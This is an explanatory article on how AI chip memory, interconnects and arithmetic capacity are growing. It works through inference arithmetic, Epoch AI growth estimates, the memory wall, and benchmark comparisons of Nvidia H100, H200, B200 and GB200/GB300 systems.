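# How fast AI systems' memory, interconnection and reasoning power are growing, and whether materials and energy will limit them

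## Memory, links and arithmetic in an AI system

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI hardware, and many of the growth figures in public debate come from its databases.

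An AI chip holds numbers in memory, moves them over wires and does arithmetic on them. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, lists three limits on any program: operations per second, bytes per second and bytes of memory. The world's supply of all three has been multiplying every year, and people disagree about whether factories, electricity, raw materials or money will stop that growth. Some of the disagreement comes from figures that count different things, so this section starts with what happens inside the machine.

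### One token's path through a model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens one at a time. It consists mostly of weights, numbers that the developer sets during training by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them so that it predicts the next token better. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

A model's weights take up a lot of memory. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses as a worked example, has about 1 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they occupy 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has a memory capacity of 180 gigabytes and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read that memory) of 8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The weights alone therefore fill most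 of the memory of three B200s. This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor.

Suppose a user sends 8,000 tokens of text and gets 1,000 back. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens in parallel. For every token, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", short lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. The chips store these in the KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, this user's cache takes up about 280 megabytes.

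Then decode begins, and the chips produce the reply token by token. They turn the latest token into a list of numbers, read the first layer's weights from HBM and multiply the numbers by them. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition. The attention step reads the whole KV cache, comparing the new token with every stored key and blending the matching values. Operators usually spread a large model over several chips, so each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must exchange these before the next layer can start. After the last layer, the chips compute a score for every possible next token. Software picks one, the chips add its keys and values to the cache, and the cycle repeats.

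*A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and chips together, describes token generation as reading all the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every token. That is right for a model that uses all its weights each time, but Kimi K2.6 is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, so serving a single user requires far less reading. When more than about 100 users share a machine, their tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the machine has to read nearly all the weights.

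Chips exchange data over two kinds of link. Very fast links join a small group of chips, such as the 72 in an Nvidia NVL72 rack, into a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network joins the racks. Even the fast links are slower than memory. According to Nvidia datasheet figures cited in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, an H100 can read its own HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second, while its links to other chips carry 0.9 terabytes per second, counting both directions. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out that inference used to fit on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer with a network built for bandwidth. Decode sends many small messages, for which latency (the delay before a message arrives) matters more than bandwidth.

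Training uses the same forward pass and adds a backward pass that computes how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The training text is known in advance, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel, as in prefill.

### The longer of two times

Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP, which are single operations on numbers with a fractional part. They rate chips in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can do per second. As a rough rule, halving the bits in each number doubles a chip's rating.

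How long does a step take? Epoch AI uses a simple approximation:

time for a step = the longer of (arithmetic time, data-movement time)

Counting only the longer of the two times is reasonable because it is often so much longer that adding the other would hardly change the total. When the two times are close, the tasks can overlap, since a chip can load the next layer's weights while it calculates with the current ones.

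In this example, one H100 runs a model with 8 billion one-byte weights to produce one token for one user, with a negligible KV cache. The chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

- Arithmetic: 2 × 8 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.008 milliseconds
- Data movement: 8 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion per second ≈ 2.4 milliseconds

The step takes 2.4 milliseconds, which allows about 420 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double the output rate, but extra FLOP/s would not increase it.

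This result depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. *QuantSpec* (2025) credits the measure to Williams and colleagues (2009). Here the intensity is 2. The matching figure for hardware is its peak operations per second divided by its peak bytes per second, called machine balance in the slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory. For the H100 it is about 590. A task is memory-bound if its intensity is below the machine balance and compute-bound if it is above.

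Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 1,000 times, so the arithmetic intensity rises to about 2,000. The arithmetic now takes about 8 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 2.4 milliseconds.

Operators can raise the intensity of decode by serving many users in one batch, because a single read of the weights then serves all of them. If weights were the only traffic, about 295 users would bring the H100 to balance. But each user brings a separate KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives its size for a common type of model:

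cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

With 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, all typical for a model of this size, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up about 1 gigabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 68 users after the weights are loaded, less than a quarter of the batch needed for balance. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) defines the cache's share of memory traffic as the bytes of all users' caches divided by the combined bytes of the caches and weights. For these 68 users, the share is 90%. A step now takes about 24 milliseconds. Total output is nearly seven times what it was with one user, but each user gets only about 42 tokens per second.

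In this example, memory capacity limits how many users the system can serve at once and memory bandwidth limits how fast it serves them, while the arithmetic units are mostly idle. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that buyers who need several chips just to hold a large model must also pay for all the arithmetic units on those chips. A review of the field, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding FLOP/s. It also notes that a read from external memory uses roughly 100 times as much energy as a read from on-chip memory. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. The review's prediction seems sound for decode, but less so for training and long prompts, where arithmetic is still the slower part.

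All these times are best cases. When Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The second figure probably understates the memory's performance, because it also reflects time spent on the links.

### A common unit, and what it leaves out

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

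H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory or links. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but its 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth make it clearly the better chip for decode. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that worldwide capacity for "agentic" inference (long, multi-step work by AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in H100-equivalents is therefore growth in rated arithmetic, and may understate or overstate how much more work the chips can do.

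### Growth per chip, per year and in total

Even with the unit settled, a growth rate for AI computing can refer to at least three things: the performance of each chip, the capacity manufacturers ship in a given period (the flow), or all the capacity shipped to date (the stock). Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has improved by about 1.6 times a year since 2015.

Published statements sometimes confuse the stock of computing capacity with the flow of additions to it. Epoch AI wrote that "total available computing capacity" had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which sounds like a stock. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the researchers had fitted their trend to the quantities sold each quarter, which is a flow. If the flow grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same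 rate and the confusion is harmless. The two rates differ when the flow's growth speeds up or slows down, as it has since 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

We can calculate the gap from the shipment estimates behind the database. The table adds up the January 2026 edition's figures for Nvidia and Google, the two designers that edition covers throughout the period.

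| | Third quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity per chip shipped (H100-equivalents) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.05× |
| Chips shipped in the quarter | 0.66 million | 1.62 million | 2.5× |
| Flow: capacity shipped in the quarter (H100-equivalents) | 0.39 million | 1.02 million | 2.6× |
| Stock: capacity shipped since the start of 2022 (H100-equivalents) | 1.04 million | 4.10 million | 4.0× |

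Over the same twelve months the stock grew 4-fold and the flow 2.6-fold. The stock grew faster because a year of large shipments was added to a small base. The average chip barely improved because Nvidia's next generation had yet to ship and because shipments now included the H20, a weakened version for the Chinese market equivalent to only 0.15 of an H100. Leaving out chips from before 2022 somewhat exaggerates the stock's growth.

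Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. Chip designers seldom disclose sales, so the figures for Nvidia and AMD start from revenue and estimated prices (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Epoch AI also adds chips to the stock on delivery, which may be months before anyone switches them on, and does not subtract chips that have since been retired.

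Some sources give growth as an annual factor and others as a doubling time. The conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual factor)

An annual growth factor of 1.6 gives a doubling time of about 18 months, 2.5 gives 9 months, and 3.3 gives 7. Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of memory bandwidth available for inference, a factor of 4.1, gives 6. The formula is also useful for checking sources. Epoch AI states that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These cannot both be right, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, while doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Epoch AI's example of a threefold gain in computation per watt between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024 works out to 32% a year, so the lower rate looks closer.

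### What it would mean for growth to outpace its limits

The claim that AI computing is growing faster than its limits can also mean several things, and these meanings can differ widely for electricity. Each year, the performance of the largest AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold and the power they required doubled, according to an Epoch AI summary reposted by Human Progress.

If the claim means that capacity grows faster than the inputs it uses, it is true here, because a given amount of computation needed about 20% less power each year.

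Someone else may be asking whether capacity will run into a ceiling by a certain date. On the same trend the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and whether anyone can supply that much to one system is not something that growth rates can settle. The calculation needs the present level of use and the ceiling:

years until the limit = ln(ceiling ÷ present use) ÷ ln(annual growth factor of the input)

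If demand for an input doubles every year and now takes 1% of the available supply, it will take all of it in 6.6 years. If demand now takes 0.001%, that will happen in 16.6 years. The date therefore depends heavily on the starting share, and it comes later if the supply is also growing.

The strongest version of the claim is that efficiency lets capacity grow with no additional input. For electricity, this has been mostly false so far, because most of the growth in the supercomputers' performance came from using more power. Their performance doubled every nine months, but their performance per unit of power improved by a factor of only about 1.25 a year. On a fixed power supply, their performance would have doubled about every three years.

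The same trend therefore supports one answer of yes, one that is still open and one that is mostly no, and the pattern can differ for another input. Kimi K2.6 has 125 times as many weights as the small model in the H100 example, but its KV cache for 8,000 tokens is only about a quarter as large. Part of the saving comes from storing each number in one byte instead of the small model's two, and most of the rest comes from compressing the keys and values. The compression raises the arithmetic of the attention step three- or fourfold during decode. This is worthwhile on a chip whose arithmetic units are idle, because the smaller cache lets the same HBM serve more users.

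## How fast total memory is growing

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read about 70 million terabytes per second from their HBM, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI uses the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. The total averages 3.5 terabytes per second for each of the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025, slightly more than the bandwidth of one H100.

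Epoch AI calculated total bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments of each chip by that chip's bandwidth and adding the results. This was difficult for Nvidia's Hopper generation because Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, which have different bandwidths. The researchers assumed that the H200's share of Hopper shipments rose along an S-shaped curve. They generated many such curves, varying when the share passed one half, how fast it rose and where it levelled off, and gave more weight to those that agreed with six public clues. According to these clues, the H200 made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55% in the fourth quarter and 85% in the first quarter of 2025.

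The published 90% range for total memory bandwidth is 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, with growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. These ranges seem too narrow because they come from testing how much the result depends on which variant of each chip customers bought, and the underlying shipment estimates are much less certain. Some errors in those estimates cancel when the shipments are added up, but a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would shift the estimates for many quarters in the same direction.

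The total also covers only the five largest designers and omits smaller ones such as Groq and Cerebras. Like Epoch AI's computing totals, it counts chips when they ship, though some may never go into service. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page listed no newer bandwidth total between mid-September and mid-November 2026. The growth in "agentic" inference capacity that Epoch AI published in November cannot serve as an update, because it depends on arithmetic and links as well as bandwidth.

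### The total in bytes

There seems to be no matching series for memory capacity. Epoch AI measures the supply of HBM in dollars rather than gigabytes, but the available shipment figures allow a rough estimate for the end of 2025, in exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

| Chip | Number shipped | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Total memory | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
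| H100 | 2.7 million | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.22 EB | 9 million TB/s |
| H200 | 1.3 million | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.18 EB | 6 million TB/s |
| GB200 | 1.9 million | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.34 EB | 15 million TB/s |
| GB300 | 1.5 million | 279 GB | 8 TB/s (assumed) | 0.42 EB | 12 million TB/s |
| Sum | 7.4 million | | | 1.2 EB | 42 million TB/s |

The GB200 and GB300 counts come from Epoch AI. The Hopper counts combine two figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025, and Epoch AI infers a count of 1.3 million H200s from press reports. Most of the memory figures are SemiAnalysis' specifications, with the B200's figure used for the GB200. The GB300's 279 gigabytes comes from Lambda, a cloud company.

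These four chips account for about 60% of Epoch AI's bandwidth total. The rest includes Google's, Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older ones. If those have about the same ratio of memory to bandwidth as these four, total memory at the end of 2025 was nearly 2 exabytes.

TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cites an estimate that the world's factories will be able to make 40 exabytes of DRAM in 2026. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers and phones, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. All the HBM on AI chips at the end of 2025 was therefore equal to about 5% of one year's DRAM output. AI's share of manufacturing capacity is larger than this, because a gigabyte of HBM uses four times as much capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

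The growth rate of total memory in bytes is harder to estimate. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts demand in bits, but only for custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The forecast is a 35-fold rise from 2024 to 2028, or 2.4-fold a year. The firm expects memory per chip to rise almost 5-fold over the same period, so the remaining 7-fold would have to come from making more chips.

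Memory per chip has risen rather slowly. The A100 of 2020 had 80 gigabytes in the version that Epoch AI counts, and so did its successor, the H100. The B200 of 2024 had 180 gigabytes, which is growth of about 22% a year since 2020. Most of the growth in total memory has come from building more chips.

### The memory wall

Computer scientists have worried for more than thirty years that memory would hold processors back. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the problem its name. Their argument starts from the average time a processor needs to fetch a piece of data:

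average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor itself, and p is the probability that the data is already there. Wulf and McKee assumed that processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7% faster. Measured in processor cycles, a DRAM access would then take 68% longer each year. They also assumed that p was 99%, so 1% of accesses missed the cache, and that a miss initially took four cycles. The average access would therefore take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

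At least one instruction in five accesses memory. So once the average access takes more than five cycles, the program spends all its time waiting for data, and a faster processor does not finish it sooner. Wulf and McKee expected computers to reach this point in less than a decade.

They also wrote that the prediction was "probably wrong", because every similar forecast in the previous thirty years had failed on some unstated assumption. The memory wall did not arrive when predicted, which HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) attributes to caches that had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and gained extra levels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1995 calculation already assumed a perfect cache, one that misses only data the program has never used before. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* offers a more convincing explanation, that the main error was assuming a fixed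 miss rate. As a program keeps working on the same data, a smaller share of what it requests is new, so its miss rate falls. Clock speeds had also stalled by 2008, although chipmakers kept widening the gap between processors and memory by putting more cores on each processor.

Caches help much less with a large language model, because each decode step reads gigabytes of weights, far more than a cache can hold, and the next step reads them again. Gholami, Yao and colleagues revived the argument for this kind of program in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). They fitted trends to twenty years of server hardware and found that every two years, peak arithmetic speed had tripled while DRAM bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold. Over the full twenty years, arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold.

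Gholami and colleagues also ran two older language models of similar size on an Intel processor, one request at a time. BERT-Base reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token after another. The two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data. They note that the result may not hold for large batches.

Wulf and McKee were concerned with latency, and Gholami and colleagues mainly with bandwidth. Since then bandwidth has improved much more than latency. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia-style chips rises roughly 2- to 3-fold with each generation, while memory latency "has not improved at all". Latency has little effect at ordinary serving speeds, but it begins to matter when an operator wants a token in less than a millisecond, because the fixed delays then take up much of the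 time.

### Has bandwidth really outgrown arithmetic?

Total memory bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, while Epoch AI puts the growth of total computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year. These rates appear to contradict Gholami and colleagues. The boom in chip sales cannot explain why bandwidth has grown faster, because each extra chip adds to both totals.

Most of the gap probably arises because one figure tracks the total shipped since 2022 and the other tracks quarterly sales. For Nvidia and Google chips, too, the total computing capacity shipped grew faster than the capacity of new shipments.

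A rough check supports this. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the computing total at 15 million in January 2026. Dividing the bandwidth total of 70 million terabytes per second by that number gives 4.7 terabytes per second for each H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 has 3.35. The bandwidth total may include an extra quarter of shipments. If so, the computing total should be nearer 20 million, which brings the result down to about 3.5.

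The growth rates of 4.1 and 3.3 are probably not comparable. If they were, bandwidth per H100-equivalent would have risen 24% a year and nearly doubled in three years, so the average chip of 2022 would have had only about 2 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent. That seems too low, because older chips had more bandwidth relative to their computing speed than newer ones on the long trend that Gholami and colleagues measured.

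So bandwidth has probably not outgrown 8-bit arithmetic by close to 24% a year, but it seems to have kept up, unlike in the previous two decades. Nvidia's recent chips show how this happened.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Bytes read per thousand operations | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 1.7 | 24 ms |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 2.4 | 29 ms |
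| B200 | 4,500 trillion | 1.8 | 23 ms |

The B200's 8-bit speed in this table is half of the 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that SemiAnalysis lists. The H200 has more bandwidth than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, and the B200 roughly returned to the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed. Because the H200 went from 5% to 85% of Hopper shipments in three quarters, the average Hopper chip's bandwidth rose by about a third over that time, while its arithmetic speed didn't change.

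The last column gives the time for one decode step that reads a chip's entire memory, when that memory is full of weights and caches. This time has hardly changed from chip to chip. A newer chip with a full memory serves more users at once, but each gets tokens at about the same speed as before.

Keeping memory in step with arithmetic costs money. HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2025) calls scaling memory this way "expensive and wasteful" because the memory is far from the processor and the connections between them are narrow. It proposes doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory chips.

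### What buyers get for the extra memory

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory and bandwidth, so comparing the two is a convenient test of the memory wall. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. Bandwidth accounts for a factor of only 1.4, and capacity probably accounts for the rest. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for users' KV caches on an H100 and 71 gigabytes on an H200.

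If that explanation is right, the H200's advantage should grow with the length of the text, because longer texts need larger caches. CloudRift, a company that rents out such chips, found this pattern in *Blackwell Dominates*, a test that ran the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on servers with eight chips each.

| Context length | Eight H100s | Eight H200s | H200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 7,816 tokens/s | 10,449 tokens/s | 1.3× |
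| 16,000 tokens | 2,834 tokens/s | 5,588 tokens/s | 2.0× |

Both machines slowed down a great deal at the longer context, the H100s by 64% and the H200s by 47%.

### Four-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to number formats with fewer bits. This changes the ratios above. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B200 reads 0.9 bytes per thousand operations, half as many as in 8-bit.

This makes no difference for the weights. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip still reads 1.8 weights per thousand operations. It does matter for the KV cache, which operators often store with more bits than the weights. Lambda's 2026 entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, used 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. When such a system moves from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, its cache stays the same size. With long contexts, the cache makes up most of the memory traffic, so faster arithmetic mostly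 adds idle time.

The next generation will probably widen this gap. NVIDIA lists its Vera Rubin platform at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If that figure is for a single chip and is counted the same way as the B200's, Rubin would need 44 terabytes per second of bandwidth to keep the B200's ratio. An ordinary generational improvement of 2- to 3-fold would give it 16 to 24 terabytes per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that HBM4, the next type of HBM, doubles the width of the memory's interface to 2,048 bits, which helps but would not be enough by itself. Computing speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth for 4-bit operations, though for now it has stopped doing so for 8-bit operations.

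### Getting by with less memory

Storing each weight in fewer bits also saves memory. Wing VC estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, including overheads, which is more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. At one byte per weight, the weights take up 405 gigabytes and fit on that server. Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit weights have little effect on accuracy during inference and can make a model up to eight times smaller and faster.

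The eightfold saving applies to a model that starts with 32-bit numbers. Moving a model from 8 bits to 4 only halves its size, and going below 4 bits is still difficult. Wulf and McKee criticized the remedies of their own day for the same reason, calling them "one-time boosts" that delay the memory wall without changing the underlying trend.

Shrinking the KV cache can save more memory. The small model in the earlier H100 example stored each cached number in two bytes, which left room for 68 users with 8,000 tokens each. With one byte per number, there is room for 137 users, and with half a byte, 274. The chip's memory is full in each case, so a step still takes about 24 milliseconds, but the chip produces two or four times as many tokens in total. Whether the answers stay as good depends on the model and the task.

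With sparse attention, the chip keeps the whole cache in memory but reads only the parts that seem relevant to the next token. In the same example, caches make up 90% of the traffic. If the chip read a tenth of each cache, total traffic would fall to 19% of what it was, and a step would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 24. This is a best case, because the chip also has to work out which parts are relevant. The method saves bandwidth but little or no capacity, because a later token may need a part that this one skipped.

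During training, developers normally store the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. They can instead discard some and recompute them when needed, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five for 20% more arithmetic, according to Gholami and colleagues. This is worthwhile on hardware with spare arithmetic capacity.

None of this has reduced the demand for memory so far. Gholami and colleagues observe that whenever chips gained memory, researchers designed larger models. The same seems to be happening with context length. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) used contexts of more than a million tokens in a test of coding agents they built for SemiAnalysis. At that length, the small model's cache would take up 131 gigabytes for a single user, more than an H100 can hold. Even Kimi K2.6's heavily compressed cache would take up about 35 gigabytes.

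### Server memory and flash

Operators can also move caches out of HBM. A coding agent often stops to run a program or wait for its user, and its cache takes up expensive memory in the meantime. If the system discards the cache to free space, it has to repeat the whole prefill when the agent resumes. TrendForce (2026) describes two Nvidia products that avoid this. Dynamo, software from March 2025, moves idle caches to the server's ordinary DRAM or to solid-state drives, which use flash memory. CMX, a storage system introduced in January 2026, holds even larger amounts.

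These tiers are far slower than HBM, but they only need to deliver a stored cache faster than the chip can recompute it. In the H100 example, prefill for 8,000 tokens takes about 65 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed and produces a cache of about 1 gigabyte. Storage would therefore have to deliver more than 16 gigabytes per second, which is about a two-hundredth of the H100's memory bandwidth. In practice the chip computes more slowly than its rating, so somewhat slower storage would also work.

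How much this saves depends on how often a request repeats text that the system has already processed. In the workload that Quilici and colleagues built, the system could reuse more than 95% of the cache. Without stored caches, the chips would do about twenty times as much prefill.

Decode still needs HBM, because at 16 gigabytes per second, rereading the cache for each token would take 65 milliseconds for one user alone. The system has to copy the cache back into HBM before the reply can begin. Server memory and flash let an operator keep many more conversations open, but they don't increase the number that the chips can answer at once.

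## How fast the links between chips are growing

When a model is too large for one chip, its speed also depends on how fast the chips running it can exchange data. Four measures describe these connections: the bandwidth of each chip's fast links, the number of chips those links join into a scale-up domain, the bandwidth of the scale-out network between domains, and the bandwidth between sites.

Nvidia calls its fast link NVLink. The table gives bandwidth per chip in one direction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, took the scale-out figures for the three older chips from Nvidia's datasheets. The GB300's figures appear in *InferenceX v2*, a set of SemiAnalysis benchmark results by Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026).

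| Chip | NVLink | Chips in the scale-up domain | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 150 GB/s | 8 | 6 GB/s |
| A100 (2020) | 300 GB/s | 8 | 25 GB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 450 GB/s | 8 | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 (2025) | 900 GB/s | 72 | 100 GB/s |

Over these eight years, NVLink bandwidth grew about 25% a year and scale-out bandwidth about 41%. Nvidia's usual scale-up domain stayed at eight chips until 2024, when the company began linking whole racks. A few earlier systems had larger domains, such as the 2018 DGX-2 with 16 V100s. Nvidia lists its next generation, Rubin, at 1,800 gigabytes per second each way, again with 72 chips in a rack.

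From the V100 to the H100, a chip's 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about 8-fold, while its NVLink bandwidth only tripled. As with memory, most of the growth in the world's total link bandwidth must have come from making more chips.

Google builds much larger domains, which it calls pods. A pod had 4,096 chips in the TPUv4 generation of 2021 and has 9,216 in the TPUv7 generation of 2025, so pod size grew about 22% a year. Each TPUv7 has about 600 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth in each direction. Pod sizes are not directly comparable with Nvidia's 72, because a TPU is linked to only six neighbours and its messages to other chips must pass through the chips in between. In an NVL72 rack, switches connect every chip to every other at full speed.

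### Why a divided model needs links

Engineers have four main ways of dividing a model's work, and each creates its own traffic:

- **Data parallelism:** Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. In training, the groups must combine their results before every update to the weights.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** Each group holds some of the layers and passes its output to the group with the next layers.
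- **Tensor parallelism:** Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes partial sums. The chips must add these up after every one or two multiplications.
- **Expert parallelism:** Each chip holds some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, every token's numbers travel to the chips with the chosen experts and back.

Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent exchanges. Suppose eight H100s share the small 8-billion-weight model from the earlier examples. For each number in a sum, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each of n chips must receive at least 2(n − 1)/n numbers. A model of this size typically represents a token as 4,096 numbers, here of two bytes each. With 32 layers and two sums per layer, the traffic is:

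bytes received per chip per token = 2 × 7/8 × 4,096 × 2 × 2 × 32 ≈ 0.9 megabytes

NVLink carries that data in 2 microseconds, while each chip needs 300 microseconds to read its eighth of the weights, so bandwidth is not a problem here. Latency adds much more time, because each exchange among eight chips takes about 10 microseconds however little data it carries, and one token needs 64 exchanges, or 640 microseconds. Eight chips would then produce a token in about 0.94 milliseconds, against 2.4 for one chip, making them only about 2.5 times as fast.

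### Racks of 72 chips against servers of eight

Bandwidth matters much more when a large mixture-of-experts model serves many users. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. Most of its layers have 256 experts, of which each token uses eight. Spreading the model over 64 chips instead of eight reduces the number of experts each chip holds per layer from 32 to four, which frees memory for KV caches. Each expert also receives tokens from eight times as many chips, so each read of its weights serves more tokens.

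Placing a model's experts on different chips increases the traffic between them. R1 represents a token as 7,168 numbers. If the chips send these to eight experts at one byte per number and return the results at two bytes, a token generates about 172 kilobytes of traffic per layer, or 10 megabytes over the model's 58 expert layers. With 128 users per chip, that is 1.3 gigabytes per step. Sending this much data takes 1.4 milliseconds over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and 13 milliseconds over a scale-out network at 100 gigabytes per second. To give each user 60 tokens per second, the whole step has to finish within 17 milliseconds. The real traffic is somewhat lower because some of the chosen experts are on the same chip or server.

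Patel and colleagues ran R1 on both kinds of system. The H100s sat in eight-chip servers joined by InfiniBand, a common scale-out network, and used most of the same software techniques as the racks. At 116 tokens per second per user, a GB200 NVL72 rack produced up to 98 times as many tokens per chip as the H100s, and a GB300 rack up to 100 times as many. The racks cost more, but they still produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user and 65 times as many at 116.

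Links account for only a small part of the 100-fold gain. The racks used 4-bit numbers, while the H100s used 8-bit numbers. When both used 8-bit numbers, the GB300's advantage was 65-fold, so the number format seems to contribute a factor of about 1.5.

The best evidence on links is a comparison between the B200 and the GB200, which have the same processor. The B200 comes in eight-chip servers and the GB200 in 72-chip racks. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as each B200. At 130 tokens per second per user, the racks had almost no advantage and cost more per token, because batches were so small that eight chips could handle the work. Part of the almost threefold gain may come from software differences, since other B200 tests in the same article ran prefill and decode on a single server.

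That leaves a factor of more than 20 in the 100-fold result. The B200 has only about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so the chip cannot explain it. The likely reason is that 116 tokens per second is close to the H100 servers' top speed, at which they serve so few users that almost any newer system looks far better. At moderate speeds, factors of 1.5 for the format, up to 3 for the links and 2.3 for the chip multiply to about 10. This is close to the measured 9.7-fold gain per dollar, though the match is loose because racks cost more per chip.

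Software can matter more than any of these. On the same GB300 hardware, Patel and colleagues cut the cost of a million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens per second by turning on multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and checks them together. Nvidia lent some of the machines and its engineers helped tune the settings, so the results show how its hardware performs with well-optimised software.

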